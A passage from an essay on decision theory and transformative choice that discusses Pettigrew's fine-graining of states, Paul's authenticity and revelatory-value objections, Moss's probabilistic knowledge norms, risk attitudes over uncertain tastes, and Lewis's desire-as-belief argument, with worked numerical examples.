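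Good's theorem applies here because fine-graining treats her possible tastes as part of the state. When she tastes Vegemite, she learns which finer state is true, but the utilities of the finer outcomes and the rule she uses to choose stay the same. Learning how one ought to choose, by contrast, can change that rule. *The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) describes Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or give it up for an even chance of winning a mug worth 96. The gamble is worth 48 under expected utility theory, but only 0.25 × 96 = 24 under a risk-averse theory that squares the probability of winning.

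Rita has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, and an oracle offers to tell her which is correct. If she asks, she will gamble if expected utility theory is correct and keep the sticker otherwise. The expected utility of asking is 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 32 = 40, which is less than the 48 for gambling without asking. On the risk-averse theory, asking is worth only 22, so she should keep the sticker. She shouldn't ask on either theory, though it seems sensible to find out which one is correct. Russell explains that Good's theorem doesn't apply because Rita isn't certain that she will maximise expected utility after hearing the answer.

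London and Mohseni prove a related theorem about reflecting on one's values. Their agent takes one of her best options and divides it into more specific acts she hadn't considered. For example, a woman who plans to adopt might realise she could adopt either a baby or an older child. They prove that the expected gain from refining the option before choosing is strictly positive under certain conditions.

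The theorem requires that she value the original option now as much as she expects to value it after reflecting. If she expected to value it more, she should value it more already. She must also be uncertain about the utilities of the specific acts and give zero probability to their being exactly equal, which London and Mohseni ensure by using continuous probability distributions. Finally, the theorem assumes that reflecting does not itself lower her utility. If each round of reflection lowers it by a fixed amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should keep going for as long as the next expected gain is at least that amount.

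Suppose the utilities of adopting a baby and adopting an older child are independent, and her credence for each is spread evenly from −2 to 4. Each act then has an expected utility of 1, and so does adopting without choosing between them. If she would learn both utilities by reflecting, she could then pick the better act, and her expected utility would be 2.

The agent gains because she has more acts to choose from. Pettigrew's fine-graining divides states instead, and she can't choose which state is true, so dividing them doesn't increase her expected utility by itself. London and Mohseni also distinguish their results from the problems that transformative experiences raise. Their results concern commitments that the agent already endorses and can make more precise. Their theorem gives a prospective parent a reason to think about what kind of family she wants, but it doesn't show that reflection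 can tell her how much she would value a life unlike any she has known.

### Experiences that cannot be sampled

When an experience is easy to repeat, having it once can be a way of sampling it. Suppose someone offers the agent free toast with Vegemite and she has a credence of only 0.2 that she will like it. With the original utilities of 4 if she likes it and −2 if she doesn't, the toast has a mean utility of −0.8, so she should refuse if this is her only chance. But if she could also have it free at ten later breakfasts, and would like it just as much each time if she likes it now, trying it is worth −0.8 + 0.2 × 10 × 4 = 7.2, because she can refuse it at those breakfasts if she dislikes it.

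Other experiences can't be tried out like this. In Paul's vampire example, Dracula offers a person one chance to become a vampire and only a few moments to decide. The person has toured castles in Romania and talked to Dracula's minions, but can't try being a vampire for a weekend. Cath discusses another of Paul's examples, in which a blind saxophonist has a single chance to gain sight.

Parenthood is difficult to sample for other reasons. An afternoon of babysitting isn't much like 20 years as a parent, whereas a mouthful of Vegemite tastes much like a whole slice of toast with it. Adoption is also meant to be permanent, and it would be wrong to adopt a child as an experiment to discover one's own utilities.

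This is a real loss for the anxious woman. If she could learn exactly how much she would value being a parent, she would apply if the answer was 3 or 10 and decline if it was −12. With her current credences, this information would be worth 0.575 × 3 + 0.075 × 10 = 2.475. Learning which of the two distributions applies to anxious people would be worth only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, because she still would not know her own utility.

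An agent sometimes has good reason not to sample an experience, because the sample might change her utilities. A first dose of heroin would teach her what heroin feels like, but it could also create a craving. She might then choose a second dose that she would reject if she had the same information but kept her present utilities. Good's theorem doesn't imply that she should accept a free dose, because it assumes that she will use what she learns to pursue her present utilities. Dougherty and colleagues say that they have never tried heroin but can still form reasonable credences about the value of the experience, partly because other people have described it.

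## Two objections to relying on other people's reports

L. A. Paul objects that someone who bases credences about her own utilities on other people's reports isn't really making the choice for herself. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that such credences wouldn't be knowledge, and that people should act only on what they know.

### The authenticity objection

Pettigrew introduces Paul's objection with an easy choice between chocolate and strawberry ice cream. Someone who has eaten both can tell how much she would value each one by imagining eating it again. A woman thinking about adopting can't imagine parenthood this way, so she may base her credences on a survey of parents.

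Paul argues in her 2014 book that this would alienate the woman from her decision. People want to make important choices authentically, which for Paul means assessing their own preferences from a first-person point of view and living with the results. They usually do this by imagining what each option would be like. If an experience is too new to imagine, the only evidence left is how much other people value it, and a choice based on that evidence doesn't come from the agent's own point of view. Paul warns of a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality". She compares an agent who chooses this way to someone who obeys a moral code they have never made their own, or who follows a group whose values they mostly don't share.

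An agent often knows how she has reacted to new experiences in the past and has had experiences that partly resemble the new one, so the claim that she can rely only on other people's reports is too strong. But many people would still have to rely heavily on reports, so the objection remains.

The objection about authenticity needs to explain why utilities are a special case. Pettigrew points out that people take up exercise because studies of other people suggest it will improve their health, and this doesn't seem inauthentic. Paul could answer that a person's health is one more fact for her to consider, while her utilities are supposed to be her own contribution to the decision. If she takes those from a survey as well, it is hard to see which part of the decision is hers.

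Pettigrew replies that she uses the survey as evidence of what her utilities are, rather than taking them from it. That is why, in the survey where 70% of respondents assigned a high utility to being a parent, he would disregard the figure if he learned that their values were otherwise nothing like his. If he were simply deferring to the majority, learning this would give him no reason to change his mind.

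Suppose a high utility is 5, a low one is −5, and remaining childless is worth 1. A woman who uses the survey as evidence calculates the mean utility of being a parent as 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2, so she should adopt. A woman who has decided to go by the group's average utility, regardless of her own, also gets 2. Then both women learn that the sample is nothing like them. The first might return to a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis. The mean is then 0, below the 1 for remaining childless, so she should no longer adopt. The second still gets 2, because the group's values haven't changed.

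This is a good answer to the comparison with moral codes and social groups. The woman with the survey is trying to find out about herself, while someone who defers to her society on a moral question isn't trying to discover what she herself thinks. Pettigrew suggests that such a person defers because she can't make up her mind or lacks the courage to follow her own moral compass.

In another of Paul's examples, Sally has always believed that having a child would make her happy and fulfilled, but she decides against it just because research suggests that she would have greater well-being without one. Paul calls this bizarre and says that Sally is "giving up autonomy for the sake of rationality". Bykvist replies that if Sally wanted a child because she expected it to make her happy, she is still pursuing her own aim when the research changes her mind. Her choice would be bizarre if she had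 no preference of her own and obeyed a social scientist, but then she would be handing over control of her future, which goes far beyond using evidence.

Sally might also want a child for reasons that have little to do with her happiness. If so, the research is evidence about only a small part of her utility, and she would be wrong to decide on that basis alone. But her error would be treating happiness as the only thing she values, and she could make the same error if she relied only on her own imagination.

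### Whether the dispute is about access to a utility

In *Transformative Choice*, Paul (2015) discusses how people ordinarily combine introspection with testimony and other evidence, so she doesn't seem to object to using testimony as one of several inputs to a choice.

She also suggests that the agent may have no determinate utility for being a parent. This would be a more radical answer, since a survey can't be evidence of a utility that doesn't exist. Pettigrew replies that whether the utility is determinate depends on what utilities are. If a utility measures how much pleasure the agent would feel, for example, it could be fixed in advance even though the agent can't know it.

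In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) concedes more about evidence. She says that expert advice gives the agent information about values that she can't get for herself, and in that sense fills the gap in her decision, but that it can't help her understand the option. You could tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains sight, but he still wouldn't know what seeing green is like. Paul even recommends giving more credence to people whose experiences are very different from our own than we would if we relied only on our imagination.

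She thinks understanding matters because major choices involve sacrifices. A woman with a thriving career may have to accept lower earnings and slower advancement if she has a child. Even if she would be happier overall, knowing what her new life would be like could help her see why those sacrifices were worth making.

Paul adds that even reliable evidence that a choice would make you happy may not be a reason to make it. In her example, everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content, and experts predict that you would be too, but this is a bad reason to have one. Similarly, vampires' enthusiasm is evidence of what you would enjoy after becoming a vampire, which you may not care about now.

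The lobotomy example is convincing, but it is about changing values, not other people's reports. If you somehow knew without asking anyone that you would be content after a lobotomy, you would have no better reason to have one than if you had relied on reports. In Pettigrew's framework for changing utilities, you could give little or no weight to the self who would exist after the operation.

To separate access from the manner of deciding, suppose a perfectly reliable machine tells a woman that being a parent would be worth 3 to her, that remaining childless would be worth 0, and that her values won't change. She has access to every utility she needs, and according to expected utility theory she should adopt. Paul would probably still object, because she doesn't understand the life she is choosing.

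Bykvist uses a similar example, in which a crystal ball tells a man how happy and wealthy he would be as a parent, how happy the child would be, and so on. He thinks the man would still be unable to assess being a parent only if he cared about the texture of experience for its own sake. Such a person is the "texture fetishist" that Bykvist had earlier described with Stefánsson. Paul rejects the label because she thinks it is natural for a person who has to give up one kind of life for another to want to know what she is losing.

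By 2019 the dispute was mainly about how the decision is made. Pettigrew can accept that the woman lacks some understanding when she chooses and still maintain that she can calculate the expected utility of her choice from her own possible utilities. Paul would have to show that choosing without this understanding is a serious defect, which is doubtful. A patient choosing between two operations she has never had would be foolish to ignore what previous patients say, and it would be strange to call her decision inauthentic because she listened to them.

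According to Pettigrew, Paul also allows people to use statistics for trivial new experiences, such as choosing between Vegemite and Marmite based on how much other people like them. But a survey of Vegemite eaters is no more about the agent than a survey of parents is. If only the survey of parents threatens the agent's authenticity, it must be because becoming a parent is a more important choice. That view is possible, but the importance of a choice is also a reason to use all the evidence one can get.

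### Choosing in order to discover

Paul proposes instead that people choose or refuse a transformative experience according to how much they want to discover what it is like. Someone who has never eaten durian would compare discovering its taste with not discovering it, based on how much she values the discovery, not on whether she would enjoy the fruit. Philosophers call the value of such a discovery its revelatory value. If she knows this value, she can fill the gap in her decision table.

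Suppose a woman assigns a value of 2 to discovering what being a parent is like and 0 to not discovering it. If an application to adopt has a 12% chance of success, applying is worth 0.12 × 2 = 0.24, so she should apply. She can work this out without asking any parents about their lives.

Pettigrew objects that the new description leaves the outcomes as they were and changes only what the utilities measure. Anyone who eats durian for the first time discovers its taste, and there is no other way to discover it. An outcome's utility normally includes its moral value, its contribution to the agent's long-term goals, what it is like to experience and how new it is. Paul counts only how new it is. Pettigrew says that she might as well have counted only moral value or only aesthetic value, or left out only what the outcome is like, since that is the one thing the agent can't know.

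The choice between these policies can matter a lot. Suppose a woman is seriously ill and could not look after a child properly. She gives adopting a utility of −6, leaving aside what being a parent would be like and the value of discovering it. Discovering what it is like is worth 2 to her, and not adopting is worth 0. If she counts only the value of the discovery, adopting is worth 2 and she should adopt. If she leaves out only what being a parent would be like, adopting is worth −6 + 2 = −4 and she shouldn't. The second policy is clearly better here.

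Paul says that she never meant people to set other values aside. Moral values should influence these choices, but they don't settle them in the cases she has in mind. This reply deals with the case of the woman who is ill. But if the known considerations are almost balanced, what the experience would be like matters more, and Paul's method still leaves it out.

Bykvist accepts that harmless new tastes have revelatory value, but thinks that wanting to know how it feels would usually sound like a frivolous and self-absorbed reason to have a child or join a war.

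He also asks how the agent can know the value of a discovery before making it. If that value depends on what the discovery feels like, she faces the original problem again, because she hasn't had that feeling either. Paul could say that all discoveries feel much the same, but Bykvist, who has tasted Vegemite and become a parent, reports that the two discoveries felt quite different. Or Paul could say that a new discovery resembles earlier ones in the respects that matter, so the agent can estimate its value from those. But then a prospective parent could estimate the value of parenthood itself from her experience of sleepless nights, love and devotion to someone vulnerable.

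The difficulty disappears if revelatory value depends only on how much the agent wants to know what something is like, because she can often tell how curious she is. But Bykvist points out that we then don't need to describe her choice in a new way, since curiosity is just one of the things she cares about, along with morality and her own interests.

Fine-graining can also include the value of discovering what an experience is like. In the adoption example, being a parent had a mean utility of −0.8. If the figures behind that mean leave out the value of discovery, r, then including it raises the mean to r − 0.8. Suppose an application is certain to succeed and not applying is worth 0. Then she should apply if r is greater than 0.8. The value she places on discovery can therefore change her decision, but how large it must be depends on what she believes about her other utilities.

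In her 2019 reply, Paul says that the discovery involves much more than a feeling. A person who authentically chooses parenthood is choosing to discover who she will become. If she refuses, she is choosing to keep her present self, and she may do so even if she believes she would be happier as a parent. Paul cites the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy.

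This makes the motive sound less frivolous, and it explains why people who don't want children needn't be confused about their own good. But many people want both to discover a new life and to keep the one they have. Paul describes how agonising this can be but doesn't give a method for weighing the two desires. An agent who wants to compare them must again ask how much she values each, which she may also be uncertain about.

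### Moss's knowledge norms

Paul's alternative changes the utilities in the decision table. As Pettigrew notes, Moss keeps the utilities and the fine-grained states but changes which credences the agent may use.

Moss develops her view in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). On the usual view, someone who is 50% confident that her friend Kenny is in Hamburg has a credence of 0.5 in the proposition that he is there. On Moss's view, this person simply believes a probabilistic content, namely that Kenny is 50% likely to be in Hamburg. This belief can be knowledge, just as an ordinary belief can. Such beliefs can have less precise contents, for example that Kenny is more likely than not to be there. We can represent any such content by the set of probability functions that agree with it.

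Pettigrew illustrates the difference between knowing such a content and being justified in believing it. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. One person knows this and has a credence of 0.6 in heads. Another adopts the same credence from a normally reliable coin expert, who this time made up the number without inspecting the coin. Both people have justified credences, but only the first has knowledge.

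Moss thinks that credences based on statistics often fall short of knowledge for a different reason. Suppose about 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, and you therefore have a credence of 0.007 that a particular man will. You know that he is 35, and you can't rule out that the death rate for 35-year-olds, or for men, is quite different. Moss compares you to a driver who sees a real barn in a county full of fake ones. The driver doesn't know that it is a barn, because he can't rule out that it is a fake.

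A prospective parent who relies on a survey of all parents is in a similar position. The distribution of utilities might be different among adoptive parents, or among parents with as much help from family and friends as she would have. Moss thinks these alternatives are relevant because so much depends on the decision. So little is at stake in choosing between Vegemite and Marmite that similar alternatives aren't relevant, so the agent's credences can be knowledge.

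She combines this with two norms, which Pettigrew states roughly as follows:

- Probabilistic Knowledge Norm for Reasons: an agent's credences can give her a reason for a choice only if they are knowledge.
- Probabilistic Knowledge Norm for Decisions: take the set of probability functions that represents the strongest probabilistic content she knows. An option is permissible for her if and only if the correct decision theory for imprecise credences permits it for someone whose credences are represented by that set.

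In the adoption example, applying is worth 4 − 16r, where r is the agent's credence that being a parent is worth −12 to her. If r is 0.3, the survey figure, applying is worth −0.8 and she should decline. But suppose she knows only that r should be between 0.2 and 0.4. Applying is then worth anything from 0.8 to −2.4, so Moss's norms don't necessarily require her to decline. Whether they do depends on the decision theory for imprecise credences. A liberal theory permits any act that is best on at least one credence function in the set, so she may either apply or decline.

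If she knew instead that r was between 0.3 and 0.5, applying would be worth between −0.8 and −4, and declining would be best on every function in the set. So even if Moss is right that the precise figure isn't knowledge, this matters only when the agent's knowledge doesn't settle the decision.

### Pettigrew's replies to Moss

Pettigrew describes a doctor whose patient is seriously ill. In trials, a treatment cured 98% of patients and made 2% severely worse. The doctor can't rule out that the figures are quite different for patients who resemble hers more closely. By Moss's standard, her credence of 0.98 isn't knowledge and can't be her reason for giving the treatment.

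He uses this example to show that Moss is addressing a different problem from Paul's. Paul thinks that transformative experiences raise a distinct problem about a person's access to her own values. The doctor's decision involves no such experience, and it is about someone else's future. This seems right, but Moss could be mistaken about what worried Paul and still have a good objection to fine-graining.

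Although Pettigrew leaves open whether the doctor has a reason to act, the example also challenges Moss's norms. If the trials are the best evidence available and the patient will die without treatment, most people would think the doctor has an excellent reason to treat him. Moss could say that the doctor's reason is something weaker that she does know, such as that the treatment is at least 80% likely to work. But then a prospective parent could also act on weaker probabilistic knowledge, if it were enough to settle her choice.

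Pettigrew next argues that an agent's credences aren't justified if she copies them from a single survey. Suppose you know that Charlie and Craig are identical twins and that you can't tell them apart. If you see Craig in the supermarket and believe it's him, your belief is true but unjustified, because you know it might be Charlie. The driver's belief about the barn can be justified only because he doesn't realise that there are fake barns nearby. A prospective parent who knows that other reference classes are relevant is more like you in the supermarket.

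This makes the objection more serious, since most decision theorists agree that an agent with unjustified credences isn't fully rational. But the agent can avoid it by including her uncertainty about the reference classes in her credences, as the anxious woman did when she averaged a pessimistic and an optimistic distribution. She doesn't have to rule out either distribution. Pettigrew notes that many Bayesians think nobody should completely rule out any possibility, and on their view it would be unreasonable to require her to do so before her credences count as justified.

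This convincingly answers the charge that she ignored alternatives she knew about, but it doesn't cover those that haven't occurred to her. Suppose poor sleepers value parenthood much less than other people do, and the woman sleeps badly but has never wondered whether this matters. Her credences may be justified, but Moss could say they aren't knowledge, because they leave out something that affects her utility.

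Pettigrew accepts this and concludes that knowledge is too high a standard. Almost nobody knows all the causes that affect whether it will rain in the next ten minutes, so if people had to take account of all of them, they could never know in a high-stakes situation that rain was at least 50% likely. He seems right about the norm for reasons, because that norm would leave people without reasons in many ordinary emergencies. The norm for decisions is less vulnerable, because it can work with whatever vaguer contents people do know. But if those contents are very vague, a liberal theory will permit almost anything and give the agent little help.

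Moss might say that knowledge is an ideal, and that people who fall short of it aren't to blame. Pettigrew replies that probabilistic knowledge isn't always the best thing to aim for. Suppose a couple should move their wedding indoors if rain is more than 80% likely. A justified belief that rain is at least 90% likely settles the question even if it isn't knowledge, while knowing that rain is at least 50% likely doesn't. So they could reasonably prefer evidence that justifies the 90% belief to evidence that would turn the 50% belief into knowledge.

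Pettigrew also thinks that his view and Moss's may permit the same choices. If the agent's evidence justifies several credence functions equally, she can adopt any of them, so she may choose any act that is best according to at least one of them. Moss's norm, combined with a liberal decision theory, permits the same acts if the justified functions are exactly the ones compatible with what she knows. Pettigrew thinks this condition holds in the cases under discussion.

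It may not hold for someone who follows his own advice about reference classes. Suppose the anxious woman's background evidence justifies a credence of exactly 0.5 in the pessimistic distribution, but she knows only that this distribution is between 10% and 90% likely to be correct. At 0.5, being a parent has a mean utility of −1.725, so she should not apply. At 0.1, the mean is 0.7 − 4.85 × 0.1 = 0.215, so Moss's norm with a liberal theory also permits her to apply. The two views agree only if her evidence would justify a credence of 0.1 as well as it justifies 0.5.

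## Whether an outcome is worth what a utility hypothesis says

Moss's norms restrict the credences an agent may use, but not the utilities in her table. Those come from the value-under-hypothesis rule, under which an outcome is worth the number u_i assigns to it if u_i is her utility function. Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues in *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?* (2018) that several philosophers have relied on this rule without stating it, both in the debate about transformative choices and in the debate about moral uncertainty, which concerns people who don't know which moral theory is correct. He accepts that the rule is trivially true in some contexts but denies that it holds in either debate.

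For an art dealer who cares only about profit, a painting is trivially worth £500 on the hypothesis that it will bring him £500, because the hypothesis is about the very thing he is trying to get. A collector might agree about the price and still want the painting more than one that would sell for £600.

Whether the rule holds for a prospective parent depends on what her hypotheses are about. If they are about her present utility, all things considered, the rule is as safe as it is for the dealer, because on the hypothesis that she values being a parent at 10, it is worth 10 to her. If they are about how much she would value it later, the rule can fail, because someone can be sure that she would be content after a lobotomy and still not want one now. The rule can also fail if the hypotheses are about how enjoyable being a parent would be, since she may care about other things too.

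### Moral theories and the agent's own desires

The gap between a hypothesis and a desire is easiest to see in moral cases. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who is unsure whether to give her money to an effective malaria charity or to her family. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory on which the donation is worth 1,000 and helping her family is worth 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which they are worth 40 and 60. If she averages these values by credence, the donation is worth 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 and helping her family is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40.

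Makins objects that this calculation leaves out what the winner wants. Decision theory is usually a guide to pursuing one's own ends, and hers may include her family's comfort as well as doing what is right. He proposes that she ask how much she desires each option, supposing that a given theory is true. Suppose she desires the donation at 60 and helping her family at 40 if the impartial theory is true, and at 10 and 70 if the other one is. The donation is then worth 30 and helping her family is worth 58, so she should help her family. Enormous numbers in a theory no longer settle her choice, because the calculation uses the strength of her desires instead.

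David Lewis took the opposite view of such suppositions. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever. He said he would have to call this case good, because it includes a hypothesis about what is good. His actual opinion of pain affects only his credence in the case, which is almost zero. But even if Lewis is right that the case would be good, it doesn't follow that anyone should want it, since a person could accept that it would be good and still hope it never comes true.

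Makins's question is also a useful test for utility hypotheses. If I ask how much I want to be a parent, supposing that I want it to degree 10, the answer is trivially 10, but the answer is still open if I suppose instead that I would enjoy it to degree 10. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) had already offered a counterexample to averaging moral values, and blamed the assumption that values from different moral theories are comparable.

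Schulz's averaging rule for uncertain preferences is also open to the 2018 criticism. In a footnote to *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, he describes the worry as a dilemma in which accounts like his may either violate plausible principles of decision theory or give agents the wrong kind of motivation. We could illustrate the second problem with a woman who adopts a child because being a parent probably has a high utility for her. She seems to be motivated by utility when she ought to be motivated by the child.

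Schulz answers briefly that he finds this way of reasoning entirely natural and sees no objectionable motive in it. That is convincing for someone like Katherine, who is unsure whether she wants another child. If she does, her desire is for a child, and her hypotheses are only about how strong that desire is. But Schulz's answer doesn't address the other half of the dilemma. The rule could conflict with decision theory, for example over an agent's attitude to risk.

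### Enjoyment and risk

If an agent's utilities are derived from her choices between gambles, they already include her attitude to risk. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) makes this point about all standard decision theories. Someone who dislikes risking some good, such as money, has a utility function that flattens as the amount of that good increases, so it would make no sense for her to be cautious about utility as well.

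u_i might instead measure how much she enjoys something. Suppose she measures her enjoyment of fruit by what she would trade across different days, so that one fruit at 10 is as good as two at 5. She knows that she enjoys mango at 5. She has never eaten durian, and has a credence of 0.5 that she would enjoy it at 10 and 0.5 at 0. With these numbers, the rule implies that the two fruits are equally good, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

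She may not want to risk getting no enjoyment at all. Suppose her utility for a fruit is the square root of how much she enjoys it. Then

EU(durian) = 0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × √0 ≈ 1.58

EU(mango) = √5 ≈ 2.24

and she should choose the mango. The durian is only as good for her as a familiar fruit that she enjoys at 2.5, since √2.5 is also about 1.58. She should try it instead of the mango only if she is more than about 71% confident that she would like it.

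This is a failure of the rule, but it leaves the fine-grained states in place. If g_i is the amount of enjoyment according to hypothesis i, and f converts enjoyment into utility, she can replace the rule with

u(A & S & H_i) = f(g_i(A & S))

and calculate as before. The replacement won't always change her decision. In the adoption example, being a parent had a mean value of −0.8 and not applying was worth 0. If those numbers measure enjoyment and she dislikes risk, f is concave, so her expected utility for being a parent is at most f(−0.8), which is lower than f(0). She should still not apply.

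The economist John Harsanyi thought that the utility derived from a person's choices between gambles is utility in the proper sense. The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen disagreed, holding that it is just one of many numerical representations of how she ranks her options. Dietrich and Jabarian agree with Sen.

Pettigrew defines utility as how much the agent values an outcome, all things considered. This is closer to the safe reading, but it makes his utility hypotheses harder to test. A friend can tell the agent how much he enjoyed durian, but he probably can't tell her which gambles he would accept to get it. The easiest evidence to collect is about enjoyment, so she needs a view about f before she can use it.

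### Averaging before or after the uncertainty is resolved

A cautious agent also has to decide whether to be as cautious about uncertainty in her tastes as she is about uncertainty in the world. Suppose she is offered a coin toss between two familiar fruits, one she enjoys at 10 and one she enjoys at 0. Because she dislikes risk, she values the toss at 2.5, on the scale where the mango is worth 5. The durian gives her the same chances of the same amounts of enjoyment, but with the durian she is uncertain about her own tastes.

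Dietrich and Jabarian distinguish four ways of taking the average in such cases. She can evaluate an option as if each kind of uncertainty were already resolved, or as if it were still open, and she can treat the two kinds differently. For these fruits, the four methods give the following values:

| | Durian | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Both resolved (Ex-Post) | 5 | 5 |
| Only tastes resolved (Standard) | 5 | 2.5 |
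| Only the coin resolved (Reverse) | 2.5 | 5 |
| Neither resolved (Ex-Ante) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The standard method, which Schulz also uses, penalises only the risk in the coin toss. On the ex-ante method, the agent treats the durian as an even chance of 10 or 0, and her dislike of risk applies to it as well.

Dietrich and Jabarian call a method impartial about risk if it applies the attitude to risk that the agent finds credible. In their example, only the ex-ante method does so for both kinds of uncertainty, though they leave the defence of impartiality to another paper. The ex-ante method seems right in the fruit example. An agent who hates risking her breakfast on a coin toss has no obvious reason to be relaxed about risking it on her own unknown tastes. Fine-graining gives the same answer if she uses the square roots of her amounts of enjoyment as utilities, but it takes no account of her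 caution if she uses the amounts themselves.

Converting enjoyment into utility doesn't help if risk is part of what a person values. Randell argues in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* that risk is part of the value of some transformative experiences, and that this causes trouble for Pettigrew's approach within von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework. For example, a mountaineer might value surviving a dangerous climb at 10 but finishing the same climb with no danger at 6. The value of "she climbs and survives" then depends on how likely she was to fall. The expected utility formula doesn't allow this, because it keeps the utility of each outcome fixed while the probabilities vary.

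Including the danger in the description of the outcome doesn't solve the problem. The standard way to measure an outcome's utility is to compare getting it for certain with a gamble, and if she is certain to survive, the climb isn't dangerous. She would have this problem even if she knew exactly how much she valued the climb, and her uncertainty adds to it.

### Putting belief and value in the same state

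Dietrich and Jabarian object that if Savage's states include facts about value, belief and value are no longer independent. This objection applies even if u_i already includes the agent's attitude to risk. Some versions of decision theory let utility depend on the state, so that an umbrella can be worth more in the rain than in the sun. Dietrich and Jabarian say that fine-grained states that include facts about value don't fit even these theories. A plausible reason is that people can still differ over how much more an umbrella is worth in the rain, whereas everyone who accepts the value-under-hypothesis rule must give an outcome the utility u_i assigns it in any state where u_i is true.

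The loss of independence matters most to constructivists, who derive credences and utilities from preferences. In the bet on toast, the agent has a credence of 0.5 that she would like Vegemite. Suppose we double every utility in the states where she likes it, multiply every utility in the other states by 2/3, and change her credences in liking and disliking it to 0.25 and 0.75. Since 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, every act has the same expected utility as before. We therefore can't tell from her choices between these acts whether she is 50% or 25% confident that she would like Vegemite.

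A constructivist needs a further assumption to say which credence the agent has. Pettigrew, as a realist, thinks there is a psychological fact about how confident she is, so he can accept that her choices don't reveal it. The objection therefore gives him a reason to remain a realist, but doesn't show that his calculation is wrong.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Fine-graining makes an agent's valuation of an act depend on her beliefs about what she values, and Lewis published a well-known argument against a thesis of this kind, called desire-as-belief. According to this thesis, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. In symbols, V(A) = P(G), where V(A) is how much she desires A, G is the proposition that A is good, and P(G) is her credence in G. Lewis was thinking of moral goodness, but *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points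 out that G could also mean that A satisfies her own desires. If his argument worked, it would then also count against basing one's desires on one's credences about what one wants.

Lewis also assumed Invariance, the claim that learning that a proposition is true doesn't change how much she desires it. Let A be the proposition that she applies to adopt. Before she learns A, her desire for it equals P(G), and afterwards it equals P(G given A). If Invariance holds, these are equal, so A and G are independent.

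Ordinary learning can destroy that independence. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.25 to each combination of applying or not applying and G being true or false. A friend who knows her well then tells her that either she will apply or applying would satisfy her desires, or both. This rules out the combination in which she doesn't apply and G is false, and leaves the other three with a credence of 1/3 each. P(G) is now 2/3, but P(G given A) is 1/2. So she can't satisfy both the thesis and Invariance before and after the conversation.

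Another defect of the simple thesis is that it allows only two levels of goodness. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives the example of two friends, Ann and Bob, who have fallen off a boat. Saving Ann would almost certainly be good, and saving both is about twice as desirable as saving her alone. If the credence that saving Ann is good is 0.9, the thesis would require a credence of about 1.8 that saving both is good, which is impossible.

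John Broome's fallback position, the desire-as-expectation thesis, avoids both problems:

V(A) = sum over all i of i × P(the world is good to degree i given A)

Broome thought that people who believe desires determine what is good could accept this as readily as people who don't. If "good to degree i" means that the agent's desires are satisfied to degree i, his formula is very close to fine-graining with indicative supposition. It has many levels of value and uses credences given the act.

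We can check this with the applicant who had a credence of 0.5 that being a parent would suit her tastes, and 0.8 given that she applied. Broome's formula uses 0.8, so applying is worth 5.6. It is still worth 5.6 after she learns that she will apply, because her credence is then 0.8. Her valuation satisfies Invariance, but nothing requires her tastes and her act to be independent. Causal decision theory uses 0.5 at first, which makes applying worth −1. After she learns that she will apply, it uses 0.8 and the value rises to 5.6, so Invariance is false on the causal theory. Lewis's argument needs both of his premises, and each version of fine-graining gives up one of them.

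*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects Invariance for evidential decision theory too, because Richard Jeffrey's version of that theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are already sure that you will survive the day, hearing that you will tells you almost nothing new, so its value is close to zero. This seems to conflict with Broome's formula, since learning A doesn't change any probabilities given A. The paper's solution is that "good to degree i" picks out different possible worlds as the agent's desires change. The applicant doesn't need this solution if she fixes her scale by assigning numbers to two particular outcomes, because learning what she will do then doesn't change the scale.

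*A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) challenges Broome's thesis by proving that it and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. But if possible worlds can be sorted into groups by how good they are, as the thesis assumes, Jeffrey's formula for desirability entails the thesis. Every world in group i has value i, so averaging over the groups gives the same answer as averaging over the worlds. Someone who accepts Jeffrey's theory and this way of sorting worlds therefore has to reject one of the other three conditions.

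### Choosing what is probably better

In *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010), Nissan-Rozen proved an earlier triviality result about a person who discovers that his preferences are intransitive, for example because he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The person tries to repair his preferences in a way that takes account of his beliefs about which alternatives are really better. If the repair meets two natural conditions and there are infinitely many alternatives, he ends up indifferent between all but two of them.

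Schulz links this result to a requirement that Nissan-Rozen calls the Likelihood of Betterness Constraint. The likelihood that one option is better than another is a poor basis for preferring it, as an example shows. Suppose a woman is choosing where to live and gives equal credence to three hypotheses about her utilities.

| | First | Second | Third | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3.67 |
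| City | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Mountains | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2.67 |

She is two-thirds confident that the coast is better for her than the city, two-thirds confident that the city is better than the mountains, and two-thirds confident that the mountains are better than the coast. If she always preferred the place more likely to be better, her preferences would form a cycle. By mean utility, the coast ranks first, the mountains second and the city third.

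Preferences based on means can't be circular, however many places there are, because means are numbers. Fine-graining lets her form preferences without comparing how likely each option is to be better, so the 2010 result doesn't count directly against it. The result does matter to someone who has credences about which option she prefers but none about how strongly she prefers it, because she can't calculate the means.

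### Doubts about the finer outcomes

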